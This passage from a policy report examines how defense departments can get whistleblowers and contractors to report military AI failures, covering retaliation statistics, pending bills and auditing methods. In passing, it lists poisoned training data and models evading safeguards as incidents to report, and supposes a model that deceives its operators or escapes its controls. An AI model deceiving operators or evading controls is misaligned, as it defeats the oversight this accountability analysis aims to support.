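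Members of Congress asked GAO to review a 1997 flight test of the sensor and software. GAO reported in 2002 that the sensor had not cooled properly and had often detected targets where there were none. The contractors had told the government about the main problems in a series of reports in the months after the test, which counts against the charge that they hid everything. But GAO also found that the expert panel had not processed the raw flight data itself. The panel therefore neither proved nor disproved TRW's claim that the software had picked out the mock warhead.

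The court never ruled on whether Schwartz was right either. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, and the judge dismissed the case in 2003. Schwartz had lost her job and spent seven years in court. By then the Pentagon had chosen a rival company's interceptor, so TRW's software was never used against an enemy missile.

### The adviser and the armored trucks

Franz Gayl, a retired Marine officer, was a civilian science adviser at Marine Corps headquarters. In Iraq in 2006 and 2007, he learned that commanders there had urgently requested 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles in February 2005, when roadside bombs were killing Marines in ordinary Humvees. Staff in Virginia had not acted on the request. Gayl briefed congressional staff and spoke to journalists. In a January 2008 study, he blamed "gross mismanagement" for deaths and injuries that the vehicles could have prevented.

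The Marine Corps replied that its leaders had chosen Humvees with extra armor because those were available sooner, and the general who signed the request said he had been satisfied with the decision. In December 2008 the Pentagon's inspector general largely supported Gayl's account of the paperwork, reporting that the responsible officials had not developed a plan, sought money or put the request before the council that could have approved it.

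By then the Pentagon was buying the vehicles in large numbers. Defense Secretary Robert Gates had made them his top purchasing priority in May 2007 and said a newspaper article had drawn his attention to them, so the purchases were not due to Gayl alone. The number of lives saved is also disputed. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan argued in 2012 that the vehicles protected troops no better than cheaper ones with medium armor.

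Gayl received poor evaluations and lost some of his duties. In 2010 the Marine Corps suspended his clearance and sent him home on paid leave, citing his use of a portable storage device on a secure computer. When the Marine Corps moved to suspend him without pay in 2011, the Office of Special Counsel won an order blocking the move. He returned to work, and the Marine Corps settled with him in 2014.

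Burton and Gayl had allies in Congress and evidence that legislators could understand, such as a burning vehicle or an unanswered request. Schwartz's evidence was classified software and sensor data, and reviewers disagreed about what it showed. Someone who reports a faulty AI model is likely to be in her position, unless they can show people a simple error, such as a picture of a bus that the model labeled "launcher."

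### How often complainants win

The Pentagon's inspectors general reject most complaints of retaliation, though the rejection rate depends heavily on which cases are counted.

| Cases | Retaliation confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All service members' cases closed, fiscal 2014 | 23 | 4% |
| Full investigations of service members' cases by the Pentagon's inspector general, fiscal 2014 | 2 | 9% |
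| All civilian and contractor complaints closed, fiscal 2013–2015 | 12 of 1,197 | 1% |
| Full investigations of civilian and contractor complaints, fiscal 2013–2015 | 12 of 103 | 12% |
| The contractor employees among these | 1 of 26 | 4% |
| The intelligence workers and clearance holders among these | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| Retaliation investigations closed by the Pentagon's inspector general, April–September 2025 | 1 of 9 | 11% |

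The figures for service members come from GAO's *Military Whistleblower Protection*, those for civilians and contractors from GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2017), and the latest ones from DoD OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The 1 percent rate looks worse than it is because the Pentagon's inspector general passes most civilian employees' complaints to the Office of Special Counsel, and because complaints that end in a settlement do not count as confirmed cases. The inspector general settled 29 complaints in fiscal 2021, according to Whistleblower Network News.

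These rates do not measure how much retaliation occurs. Many complaints may be weak, because nearly every part of military life is regulated and telling a superior about a violation can count as a protected disclosure. Almost anyone with a bad evaluation may therefore be able to claim retaliation. Investigators most often closed service members' cases because they thought the superior would have acted the same way without the disclosure. But a superior can usually find another reason to criticize a subordinate, so investigators may reach the same conclusion when the retaliation is real. GAO checked whether the files were complete but did not question the verdicts. Independent investigators could test the verdicts better by reopening a random sample of rejected complaints.

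Once a civilian employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a punishment, the agency has to prove that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. Mandy Smithberger, of the Project On Government Oversight, told Congress in 2016 that service members have to prove the retaliation themselves, which she thought partly explained why they so seldom win.

Lieutenant Commander Shannon Bencs managed fuel for the Navy in Hawaii and warned of leaks and a disabled fire-suppression system. Her superiors removed her in May 2021, and fuel from the Red Hill storage site contaminated the drinking water of tens of thousands of people that year. According to The War Horse, she waited almost four years for the inspector general's preliminary findings. Investigators agreed that her commanding officer had a motive to retaliate, but concluded that the actions against her either didn't harm her career or resulted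 from her performance.

Such delays are common. The law allowed 180 days to investigate contractor employees' complaints unless the complainant agreed to more time, but investigations averaged 285 days in fiscal 2015. GAO found that about 85 percent of the office's investigations into retaliation and senior officials' misconduct missed their deadlines in fiscal 2018.

Even when investigators uphold a complaint, the person responsible may not be punished. In one case that DoD OIG followed up on in 2025, investigators had found that someone in a Georgia National Guard unit illegally restricted a soldier's communications. The Army closed the matter without acting against that person. In another case, an Air Force colonel had discouraged an Army major from talking to Congress, and a decision on any penalty was still pending.

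### Do rewards bring more fraud to light?

The False Claims Act offers money as well as protection. A person who sues on the government's behalf receives 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. With triple damages, an engineer who proved that a contractor had knowingly sold the Pentagon a worthless $10 million model could receive between $4.5 million and $9 million.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in healthcare, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Rewards for reporting fraud against the government are often available in healthcare because the government pays many of the bills. The paper found no sign that these rewards produced more frivolous cases. Healthcare also differs from other industries in other ways,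 so the comparison does not prove that the rewards caused the higher rate.

Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos provided stronger evidence in 2021 by using appeals court rulings that made rewards under the act more or less attractive in different parts of the country. People filed more suits where the incentives grew, and the government joined a larger share of them. Jetson Leder-Luis examined several kinds of Medicare fraud and estimated that settlements worth $1.9 billion saved the program nearly $19 billion, mostly because other providers stopped billing improperly.

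Rewards under the False Claims Act would probably expose some AI failures, but only those that involve a lie about something the government paid for. The act suits cases like that of DRI Relays, which agreed in 2025 to pay $15.7 million over allegations that it sold the Pentagon parts below military grade, because a relay can be checked against a standard. A contract for an AI model may set no standard for accuracy. Rewards also wouldn't help a sergeant who reports a fellow service member, because service members may not use the act to sue one another over their military service.

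People who report failures can suffer personally even when they are paid for reporting. In 82 percent of the cases in which Dyck and colleagues could identify the employee who exposed a fraud, the employee reported being fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties.

### New rules for complaints

On September 30, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior commanders that the inspector general system had been "weaponized" in favor of "complainers, ideologues and poor performers." ABC News (2025) reported that the Pentagon's inspector general was investigating Hegseth's handling of classified material at the time. A memo he signed that day ordered inspectors general to assess each complaint's credibility within seven working days, dismiss those they find not credible, and track people who complain repeatedly.

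Hegseth's criticism has some basis. Current and former officials told Reuters that service members can use complaints to settle scores, since an open case may delay a promotion or retirement. One official who approved of the memo thought fewer frivolous complaints would free investigators for more important work. Faster decisions would help both innocent officers and genuine whistleblowers.

But seven days is very little time to assess a complaint about an AI model. The investigator may need logs from the contractor and an engineer to read them. House Oversight Democrats objected that the memo did not specify who would assess complaints. According to Task & Purpose, the memo calls for using AI at this stage. Software could sort routine complaints quickly, but it may do badly with the first report of a new kind of failure because no earlier complaint will resemble it.

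Anonymity may matter even more. Hegseth promised "no more anonymous complaints," and an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald reported that the memo orders the inspector general to identify everyone who complains, but *Whistleblower Laws and the Military* (2025) describes the change as a proposal to limit anonymous complaints. In fiscal 2019, 46 percent of the hotline cases that led to confirmed findings came from people who withheld their names. Some of them might have come forward anyway, but if a rule deterred a third of such people, the Pentagon would lose about 15 percent of its confirmed cases.

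The memo cannot change the statutes, and it instructs officials to protect whistleblowers' rights, as Government Accountability Project notes. Its effects are still hard to measure. The Pentagon's inspector general finished 15 investigations into retaliation, restricted communications and senior officials' misconduct between October 2025 and March 2026, according to DoW OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026), compared with 16 in the previous six months. These totals leave out complaints that inspectors dismissed in the first week, where any change would appear.

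Other changes have weakened the watchdogs. President Trump fired at least 17 inspectors general in 2025, including the Pentagon's, and more than 70 percent of the inspector general posts that need Senate approval were later vacant, according to Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs*. The Pentagon has a new inspector general, Platte Moring. Trump also fired the head of the Office of Special Counsel. The office requested $31.6 million for fiscal 2027, the same as in each of the three previous years, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*.

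### A bill for AI workers and a waiver for UFO witnesses

Employees of AI companies often worry about dangers that no law yet forbids. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused in 2024 to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, although this put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

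The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors of AI companies who report substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. The protection would cover reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own managers. Workers who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later sue, and a company could not use a secrecy agreement to take these rights away. The bill was still pending in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen the current proposals.

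The bill would add less protection for engineers on defense contracts, who already have some when they report problems related to the contract. It would matter more to someone at an AI company who does not work on the Pentagon's contract but finds a dangerous fault in a general-purpose model that the Pentagon also uses. That person may not know how the military uses the model, and so could not say which contract the fault affects.

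The Pentagon can also give people permission to speak without waiting for Congress. In September 2026 it waived parts of its secrecy agreements for people with information about UFOs, officially called unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP). *Pentagon offers new ‘targeted legal relief’ for UAP whistleblowers* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the waiver covers current and former employees, service members and contractors, including people from special access programs. They may talk only to representatives of PURSUE, a White House project to collect and release government records on the subject. The Pentagon did not tell Vincent who those representatives are.

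Officials acknowledged that people had stayed silent for fear of losing their clearances or facing legal trouble. The same fear could silence an engineer who finds a fault in a secret missile's targeting model, even though a secrecy agreement cannot lawfully override the whistleblower statutes. A similar waiver could name a few cleared testers and investigators and let anyone report an AI failure in any program to them. They could then see that two programs share a fault without telling either team about the other. A waiver would not protect anyone who went to the press, and the Pentagon could presumably withdraw it.

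### Mistaken reports and the case for limits

People who report failures are sometimes wrong. An engineer may not know that another part of the system catches the model's errors, and a sergeant may have set up the equipment badly. A few people lie, and some complain to protect themselves from a bad evaluation they deserve. A false report may delay the accused officer's promotion for months, and sometimes troops have to wait for a useful weapon.

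The law allows for honest mistakes because few people could report a failure if they had to be certain. The sergeant cannot examine the model's training data, and Schwartz could not order her own flight test. But knowingly lying to investigators is a crime. A False Claims Act suit stays secret at first while the Justice Department investigates, and a judge can order a person who brings a clearly frivolous suit to pay the company's legal costs.

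Limits on who may hear a secret are well justified because they keep weaknesses from an enemy without forbidding the report. Limits on anonymity and on the time for checking a complaint are harder to defend, because they discourage true reports along with false ones. An investigator can test an anonymous claim that a model mislabels buses by running the model on pictures of buses. Anonymity is a bigger problem when the evidence is one person's word about what a superior said, and the accused can then fairly ask who is speaking.

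## Can a defense department get its own people and contractors to report AI failures?

Whistleblowers usually act against the wishes of the organization they work for. A department that wants routine reports of failures has to make reporting worthwhile for the organization too, whether that is the contractor that built the model or the program office that bought it.

### When reporting costs less than silence

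Suppose the contractor discovers why its model mislabels buses. If it tells the program office, the repair will delay the next delivery, which will cost the company $20 million. If it stays silent, the Pentagon has a 10 percent chance of finding out, and would then impose a penalty worth $100 million, such as canceling an order. The expected penalty for silence is 10 percent of $100 million, or $10 million, so a company that cares only about money stays silent. Such a company reports a fault only if:

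cost of reporting < chance of being caught × penalty for concealment

If the chance of being caught rises to 30 percent, the expected penalty is $30 million and the company reports. It also reports if the chance stays at 10 percent but the cost of reporting falls to $5 million. With the original cost and penalty, the break-even chance is 20 percent.

Discovery would normally bring the delay as well as the penalty, so silence puts $120 million at risk, and the break-even chance falls to about 17 percent. But the person who decides may not face the same risks as the organization. A manager who expects to change jobs within months can leave the risk to a successor. Many engineers would report a dangerous fault regardless of the consequences to themselves, and for them knowing whom to tell matters more than the formula.

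The Pentagon has to penalize concealment rather than the fault itself. If the company would lose the $100 million order even after reporting the fault, reporting would cost it $120 million, and silence would have a lower expected cost unless discovery were certain. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a regulator can get offenders to confess by charging them slightly less than the expected penalty for staying silent. A contractor with an honest fault has committed no offense, so the Pentagon could reasonably charge it nothing beyond the repair.

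Protecting individuals also makes companies more candid. Suppose the sergeant, a program office engineer and a tester all know about the buses, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting them. The chance that at least one does is 27 percent, which is enough to make the contractor report first.

### Confidential reports from pilots

Civil aviation has made reporting safety problems low-risk for individuals. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

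The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program the following year, but pilots were wary of confessing to an agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts may call the sender for details, then remove the names and return the part of the form that identifies the sender, date-stamped as proof of filing.

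The FAA does not use safety reports filed with NASA to punish people, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension for someone who filed a report within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the person must have had no other in the previous five years. This protection gives people a reason to report, and NASA has received more than two million reports.

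Evidence from Denmark suggests that protection itself increases reporting. In 2001 Danish legislators gave air traffic controllers confidentiality, and immunity from punishment for most of the mistakes they reported. Controllers had filed about 15 reports in the previous year, and they filed more than 900 in the first year of the new system. Incidents had not increased 60-fold, so controllers must previously have left most of them unreported.

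The public gives up some information in return. Anyone can search NASA's database and learn, for example, that pilots confuse two runways, but the entries do not identify the airline or pilot. NASA does not verify most of the accounts, and it warns that voluntary reports cannot show how often something happens.

A similar system would suit the sergeant, but removing a name does not hide the reporter if only one brigade uses the model. A Pentagon office would also struggle to match NASA's independence, because the same secretary of defense oversees both the people who collect reports and the people who punish. The aviation model is less useful for contractors. The FAA can waive the suspension a pilot fears, but no agency can reasonably promise to keep buying a bad product from a company afraid of losing its next order to a rival.

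### Two investigations of one crash

American military services go further after serious accidents. When an Air Force jet crashes, a safety board tries to find the cause quickly to prevent similar crashes. It can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the Air Force may not use their statements to discipline them. The board can make the same promise to contractors who designed, built or maintained the equipment. This protection, called safety privilege, also covers the board's deliberations and its conclusions about the cause.

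A second, legal board receives the wreckage, flight data and other factual evidence, but not the confidential statements. It reinterviews witnesses without promising confidentiality, then writes a report that the Air Force can release to families, courts and the public.

The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984). An Air Force pilot who was badly hurt when he ejected from his plane sued the companies responsible for the ejection equipment. The companies requested the confidential statements under the Freedom of Information Act, and the justices unanimously let the Air Force withhold them. Investigators strongly believe that witnesses would say less without confidentiality. This is plausible, but the evidence is mainly the investigators' own experience rather than a comparison like Denmark's.

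The public loses the most candid testimony and the safety board's view of what went wrong, which matters when the legal board's conclusions are weak. In November 2010, Captain Jeffrey Haney died in Alaska after a malfunction cut off the main oxygen supply of his F-22 fighter. The legal board blamed Haney for failing to pull out of a dive in time. In 2013, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the facts in the board's report did not adequately support that conclusion, but the Air Force stood by its finding. Outsiders could read and criticize the legal board's reasoning, but they could not check whether the safety board had reached a different conclusion.

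Britain publishes more. Its Ministry of Defence runs service inquiries, which look for causes rather than blame, and posts many of the reports online with sensitive passages removed. In 2016 it released its inquiries into the crashes of two Watchkeeper surveillance drones in October 2014 and November 2015, even though nobody had been hurt. The investigators traced the crashes partly to software that treated the drones as having landed while they were still in the air. The report on the first crash took well over a year to come out.

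A similar division could work for AI. Logs, screen recordings and error rates would count as facts and go to both investigations, while the sergeant's explanation of why the crew trusted a label would stay with the safety investigators. The facts have to stay outside the privilege, because otherwise a program office could hide a bad test result by calling it safety information.

But the existing system would rarely apply to AI. An AI system that mislabels buses in an exercise causes no injury or damage, so nobody would convene a safety board. The military command usually investigates a strike on the wrong building, as at Minab, but witnesses in these investigations generally do not have safety privilege. The people who could best explain what they expected a targeting system to check may therefore have good reason to say little.

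### The incident repository announced in 2023

In 2023 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes and oversees AI across the department, announced an AI incident repository. The repository was meant to help programs learn from one another's failures, as NASA's database does for airlines.

Little evidence suggests that the repository became a working system for the whole department. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a count of its entries, and Wiley Rein found no comprehensive federal program in June 2026. A House proposal that spring for a central reporting program did not mention an existing repository to build on. A small internal collection may still exist, and individual offices may keep their own records, but neither would help units that don't know about them.

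Staffing may be part of the explanation. A Government Accountability Office audit from October 2026 found that the office in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February. Suppose a million people use the department's AI tools and one in a thousand reports a problem each month. Those three people would receive 1,000 reports a month, or about 16 each per working day. They could count and perhaps sort the reports, but they could not investigate many. People who report a fault and hear nothing back are also less likely to report the next one.

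### Three proposals in Congress

At least three proposals in Congress would require the Pentagon or its contractors to report AI failures. The broadest is section 1501 of the May draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It would direct the Pentagon to draw on established safety reporting and to emphasize reporting without punishment.

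Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026, in the U.S. Senate on June 2. The bill focuses on developers of powerful models. Gillibrand and Jim Banks then proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act in October. Vincent quotes Banks describing that bill as a way to stop insider threats and protect America's advantage in AI.

| | House draft, section 1501 | S. 4656 | Banks–Gillibrand bill |
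|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Not fully specified; troops, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors may use a protected process | Companies that supply models the secretary designates as "frontier" | Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, among other conditions |
| What they report | AI incidents, including near misses, and vulnerabilities | Theft, spying, tampering, material vulnerabilities and worrying model behavior | Security practices, who has access to models, security incidents, vulnerabilities and worrying behavior |
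| Deadline | "Prompt" | 72 hours for theft, spying and tampering; 7 days for vulnerabilities and behavior | 72 hours for security incidents; 7 days for material vulnerabilities and behavior; accuracy certified every 90 days |
| Recipients | One Pentagon official; yearly summary to the defense committees | The under secretary for research, then six other offices; notice to the armed services committees within 7 days | The Pentagon |
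| Protection | No retaliation by the Pentagon "on the basis of that report alone" | Procedures to protect secrets and company information | Unclear from press accounts |
| Public output | None required, though the yearly report must be unclassified, apart from an annex | None required by the reporting section | Unclear from press accounts |
| Are the mislabeled buses covered? | Probably | Only if the secretary designates the model, and the risk is significant | Probably not, if the contractor is small |

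S. 4656 would do the most to inform Congress about individual incidents. The Pentagon would have seven days to notify the committees after receiving a company's report or discovering a covered incident itself, so a contractor could not keep an incident from Congress just by staying silent. The notice would have to describe the incident, the model, the likely effect on missions and any repair. Under the House draft, the committees would wait for a yearly report of totals and trends.

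But the list of incidents in S. 4656 concerns security more than accuracy. It covers stolen model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), poisoned training data and models that evade safeguards. A model that is wrong too often would count only if its errors qualified as "other behavior" that poses a significant risk and the company had not already disclosed that behavior. A company could therefore give the Pentagon a long, vague list of weaknesses when it signs the contract and later argue that it had already disclosed each failure.

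S. 4656 has a better trigger for its deadline than the Banks–Gillibrand bill, because the company does not have to decide that an issue is material before the seven days start. They start when the company discovers behavior that is described in Pentagon guidance or that a reasonable person would think likely to be material. The guidance would have to include examples. If one were "misidentifies civilian vehicles," a contractor would find it hard to argue that it had not recognized the problem.

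S. 4656 would require the Pentagon to send each report to the contracting officer, the AI and information chiefs, the head of acquisition, Cyber Command and an AI security center at the National Security Agency. The list leaves out the operational test office, even though that office could reproduce the failure in a trial. The secretary could add the office but would not have to.

Neither section 1501 nor the reporting section of S. 4656 sets a specific penalty for failing to report. S. 4656 would write the duty to report into contracts, so a company that ignored it would be in breach, but the Pentagon might hesitate to punish a supplier it depends on. The Banks–Gillibrand bill's requirement for certification every 90 days could have more effect. A knowingly false certification is a crime and could also lead to a suit under the False Claims Act, so an executive who must sign has a personal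 reason to ask the engineers what they know.

Other parts of the proposals would make anyone who hides a failure more likely to be caught. The House draft calls for a way to get logs, system data and model information quickly when something goes wrong. S. 4656 would require logging and record retention before the Pentagon deploys AI for its riskiest uses, which include recommending targets. If the software had to record every label the sergeant deletes, the contractor could no longer count on the errors staying hidden.

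Some lawmakers prefer a lighter approach. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Ronny Jackson offered in June, would have the Pentagon write voluntary guidance for AI contractors on spies and other insider threats. This may help a firm that wants to improve its security but doesn't know how, though it wouldn't make a firm disclose a fault it would rather hide.

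### How the House program would handle a report

Under the May draft, the official in charge of the House program would sort every incident into one of three levels of response: local, program, or department-wide. For incidents at the top level, the Pentagon would need a written plan to correct the problem and would have to confirm that any measures in the plan were in place before operational use continued.

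This is the strongest safeguard in the draft because it links reports to repairs. It also gives officials a reason to avoid the top level. A commander who wants to keep using a model will argue that the buses are a local matter, and a program manager will say that retraining the crews is enough. The draft sets no criteria for choosing a level. If the yearly report listed how many incidents the official had moved down a level, and who had asked for it, legislators could see how often this happened.

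The official would also need access to the contractor's data, a separate point of dispute in the same defense bill. The House and Senate texts would both presume that the government has broad rights to use the technical data contractors deliver, unless a contractor proves otherwise. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) opposes this change. The Chamber argues that the government can already negotiate for and buy extra rights, and it supports mediation between the government and industry instead. Companies have a fair claim to protect designs they paid for themselves, but contracts should settle access to logs in advance. If the Pentagon has to negotiate for a log after a failure, the contractor can delay the investigation.

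### Did section 1501 survive?

MeriTalk reported that the program, now section 1502, remained in the bill that the House passed on July 22. The vote was 216 to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). A week earlier, the Senate had fallen short of the 60 votes it needed to open debate on its own bill, S. 4784.

The 2027 National Defense Authorization Act was not final as of early December. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's version. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include limits on military AI. Negotiators can drop or rewrite a section at this stage, so the program may not become law even though the House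 passed it.

Since the late 1970s, Congress has completed the yearly defense act an average of 45 days after the start of the fiscal year, and sometimes much later, so the delay is not itself a bad sign. But negotiators in a hurry have less time to fix a vague definition or a weak protection.

### "On the basis of that report alone"

If a person makes a report in good faith, Section 1501 of the May draft would bar the Pentagon from punishing them "on the basis of that report alone." Wiley Rein warns that this may offer contractors less security than they hope for, mainly because of the word "alone."

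Suppose a contractor reports the buses in March. In September the program office decides not to renew the contract, citing the report, a late delivery and a cheaper competitor. Because the report was only one of the reasons, the clause may not protect the contractor. Almost every contractor has delivered something late, so an office can often cite that as well. The rule for civilian whistleblowers is better because their disclosure only has to have contributed to the punishment.

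A contractor can estimate how much this weakness adds to the cost of reporting. If it thinks a report has a one-in-five chance of losing it a renewal worth $100 million, the expected cost rises by $20 million. A company that would have reported a fault at a cost of $5 million now faces an expected cost of $25 million, and stays silent unless its chance of being caught is at least 25 percent.

There is a good argument for the word "alone," though, because the Pentagon must be able to stop buying a model that mistakes buses for launchers, even if the contractor was the first to report the problem. Without such a limit, a company with a failing product could file a report to make its contract harder to cancel. Pentagon rules on computer security use similar wording. A contractor's report of a cyber incident does not, by itself, count as evidence that its security was inadequate, but officials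 can look for other evidence.

Better wording would let the Pentagon act on a reported fault exactly as if its own testers had found it, but would bar it from punishing the company further for the report. The company might still lose the order because of the fault. The wording could also set a harsher penalty for faults that a company knew about and hid.

The May draft has two other gaps that are easier to miss. It would prohibit retaliation only "by the Department," so it would not stop a contractor from firing the engineer who filed the report. Other whistleblower laws may protect that engineer, but they have their own conditions. The draft's protection also applies to reports made through the new protected process, while the duty to report promptly is in a different subsection. If a contractor meets that duty by sending an ordinary email to the responsible official, its report might not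 be protected.

### Would suppliers share less?

Wiley Rein's worry that contractors will hesitate to show the government unfinished models is reasonable. The House program would cover development and testing as well as use, and unfinished models fail often. If each failure could start an official record, a company may prefer to withhold the model until it has fixed the embarrassing flaws.

How much a company can hold back depends on how much it needs the military's business. A firm that relies on defense contracts can complain but will probably comply. A large AI developer earns most of its money elsewhere, so it could decline the work or offer the military an older, better-understood model. Offering an older model might not be bad for safety, but it would conflict with the Pentagon's wish for new models within 30 days of release.

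Experience with cyber incidents suggests that the danger is manageable. Defense contractors have had to report many such incidents within 72 hours for about a decade, and the large contractors still compete for the Pentagon's business. But companies may resist AI reporting more, because a company with a faulty model has only itself or its customer to blame and can't present itself as the victim of a crime, as a hacked company can.

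Companies support information sharing when the law protects them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants Congress to extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is due to expire this month. The act shields companies from lawsuits over sharing cyber threat information in the approved way, and exempts what they share with the government from public records requests. Similar protection would probably lead to more reports of AI failures, but journalists could not obtain those reports, and perhaps injured people could not use them in court. Congress could limit these drawbacks by protecting only the report and leaving the underlying logs and test results subject to the usual rules.

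A lighter reporting duty for prototypes would also help. A contractor could keep a shared log of errors during development, which the program office could read at any time, and file formal reports only once troops begin to use the model. Faults that also affect a model already in service would still need immediate formal reports. The Pentagon could interpret the House draft's local level to allow such a log.

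### Reporting waivers for autonomous weapons

Congress already requires a narrower kind of report. Under section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 defense act, the Pentagon must notify the defense committees when it waives the senior-level review of autonomous weapons required by Directive 3000.09. Certain autonomous weapons must pass this review before development and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive it, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

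A waiver notice helps legislators decide which weapons to scrutinize, since a weapon that skipped a review is more likely to have undiscovered faults. Filing one also carries little risk for a program manager, who is admitting an urgent need rather than a failure. But the Pentagon does not have to report afterward on how the weapon performed.

Much military AI never needs a waiver. The senior review does not apply to weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected, or to software that recommends targets without being part of a weapon. Maven, the system used at Minab, is in the second group, so the notices to Congress would not have covered it. S. 4656 would fill much of this gap by requiring the Pentagon to notify the armed services committees 15 days before it first deploys a high-consequence category of AI, including AI that supports lethal targeting. In extraordinary circumstances,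 the Pentagon could wait until 48 hours after deployment. Since the notice covers a category rather than each system, one early notice about "target recommendation" might be the only one the committees receive about systems of that kind.

### How far civilian incident laws reach

Some AI developers that supply the Pentagon must also report incidents under civilian laws. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline from January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to regulators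 without undue delay.

These laws cover little military AI. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but it excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The EU act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The small contractor behind the target-recognition model would probably fall outside all three laws because it does not develop a large general-purpose model.

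Civilian reporting can still reveal faults that matter to the military. If a developer finds that its commercial model deceives its operators or escapes its controls, the version on a classified network may do the same. The developer might then have to tell California before it has to tell the Pentagon, unless its defense contract requires it to report such faults. S. 4656 would require a company to state whether it had reported an incident to another federal agency, but not whether it had told a state or the EU. Requiring companies to disclose state and EU reports too would take little extra work, and it would let the Pentagon check whether a supplier had been more candid with civilian regulators.

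Information is much less likely to travel the other way, out of defense programs. A developer may never see a failure, and if it does, secrecy rules may forbid it from reporting what it saw. If a general-purpose model gives a planner a false answer on a classified network, civilian regulators will probably never hear of it, even if the same fault could harm commercial customers.

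## How could outsiders trust a report they cannot fully see?

Suppose the House's reporting program becomes law, and the Pentagon's first yearly summary lists no significant AI incidents. That could mean the department's AI is safe, its officials missed failures, or they are lying. The summary would read the same in each case, and few readers would have the clearance to check the underlying records.

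A military may lack the means to verify reports of harm. In May 2026, the top American commander in the Iran war dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The same day, the Pentagon's inspector general disclosed that the military had stopped funding a database that could have helped (The Intercept, 2026).

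A count of zero can also depend on who is counted. The Pentagon counted no civilian deaths from its 2025 strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The Pentagon's figures exclude people it considers to have lost civilian protection by taking part in hostilities, which may explain the zero.

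The first step is to make officials state something others can check. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a checkable claim has to name the rule, actions, and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and who writes those records. "No significant incidents" does none of this. A better version would be: "Between January and June, the model labeled a civilian vehicle as a military one in 36 of 4,000 missions, according to recordings kept by the test range."

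An auditor could find that such a claim is supported, contradicted or undecidable. One well-documented exception is enough to contradict a claim that something never happened, but supporting it requires evidence that no mission is missing from the records.

| Remedy | What it can prove | What it leaves open | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared outside auditors with raw logs | Whether unreported incidents are common | Rare incidents, and any the auditors don't recognize | A few more people know the details |
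| Public counts and rates | Little alone, but others can check the figures and compare years | Whether the count is complete | Small for the whole department, larger for one system |
| Fixed release dates | Whether earlier statements were true | What is happening now | An enemy may learn of a fault that newer models share |
| Digital fingerprints held outside | That a record existed by a certain date and has not changed | Events nobody recorded, and entries that were false from the start | Very small |

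### Auditors with access to the raw logs

Auditors with security clearances can read what the public can't and publish a short verdict. They should be independent of both the program and the military service that uses the system. They also need the raw logs, including the video, the model's labels and any changes the operator made, because an exercise summary might say only that the model performed as expected and omit that a sergeant deleted eleven of its labels.

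Auditors can check a random sample of missions instead of all of them. Suppose 10 percent of missions contain an incident that nobody reported. A mission picked at random then has a 90 percent chance of containing none, and the chance that *n* random missions include at least one unreported incident is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is about 90 percent for 22 missions and about 95 percent for 29. The total number of missions hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample.

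| Share of missions with an unreported incident | Missions to check for a 90% chance of finding one | Missions to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

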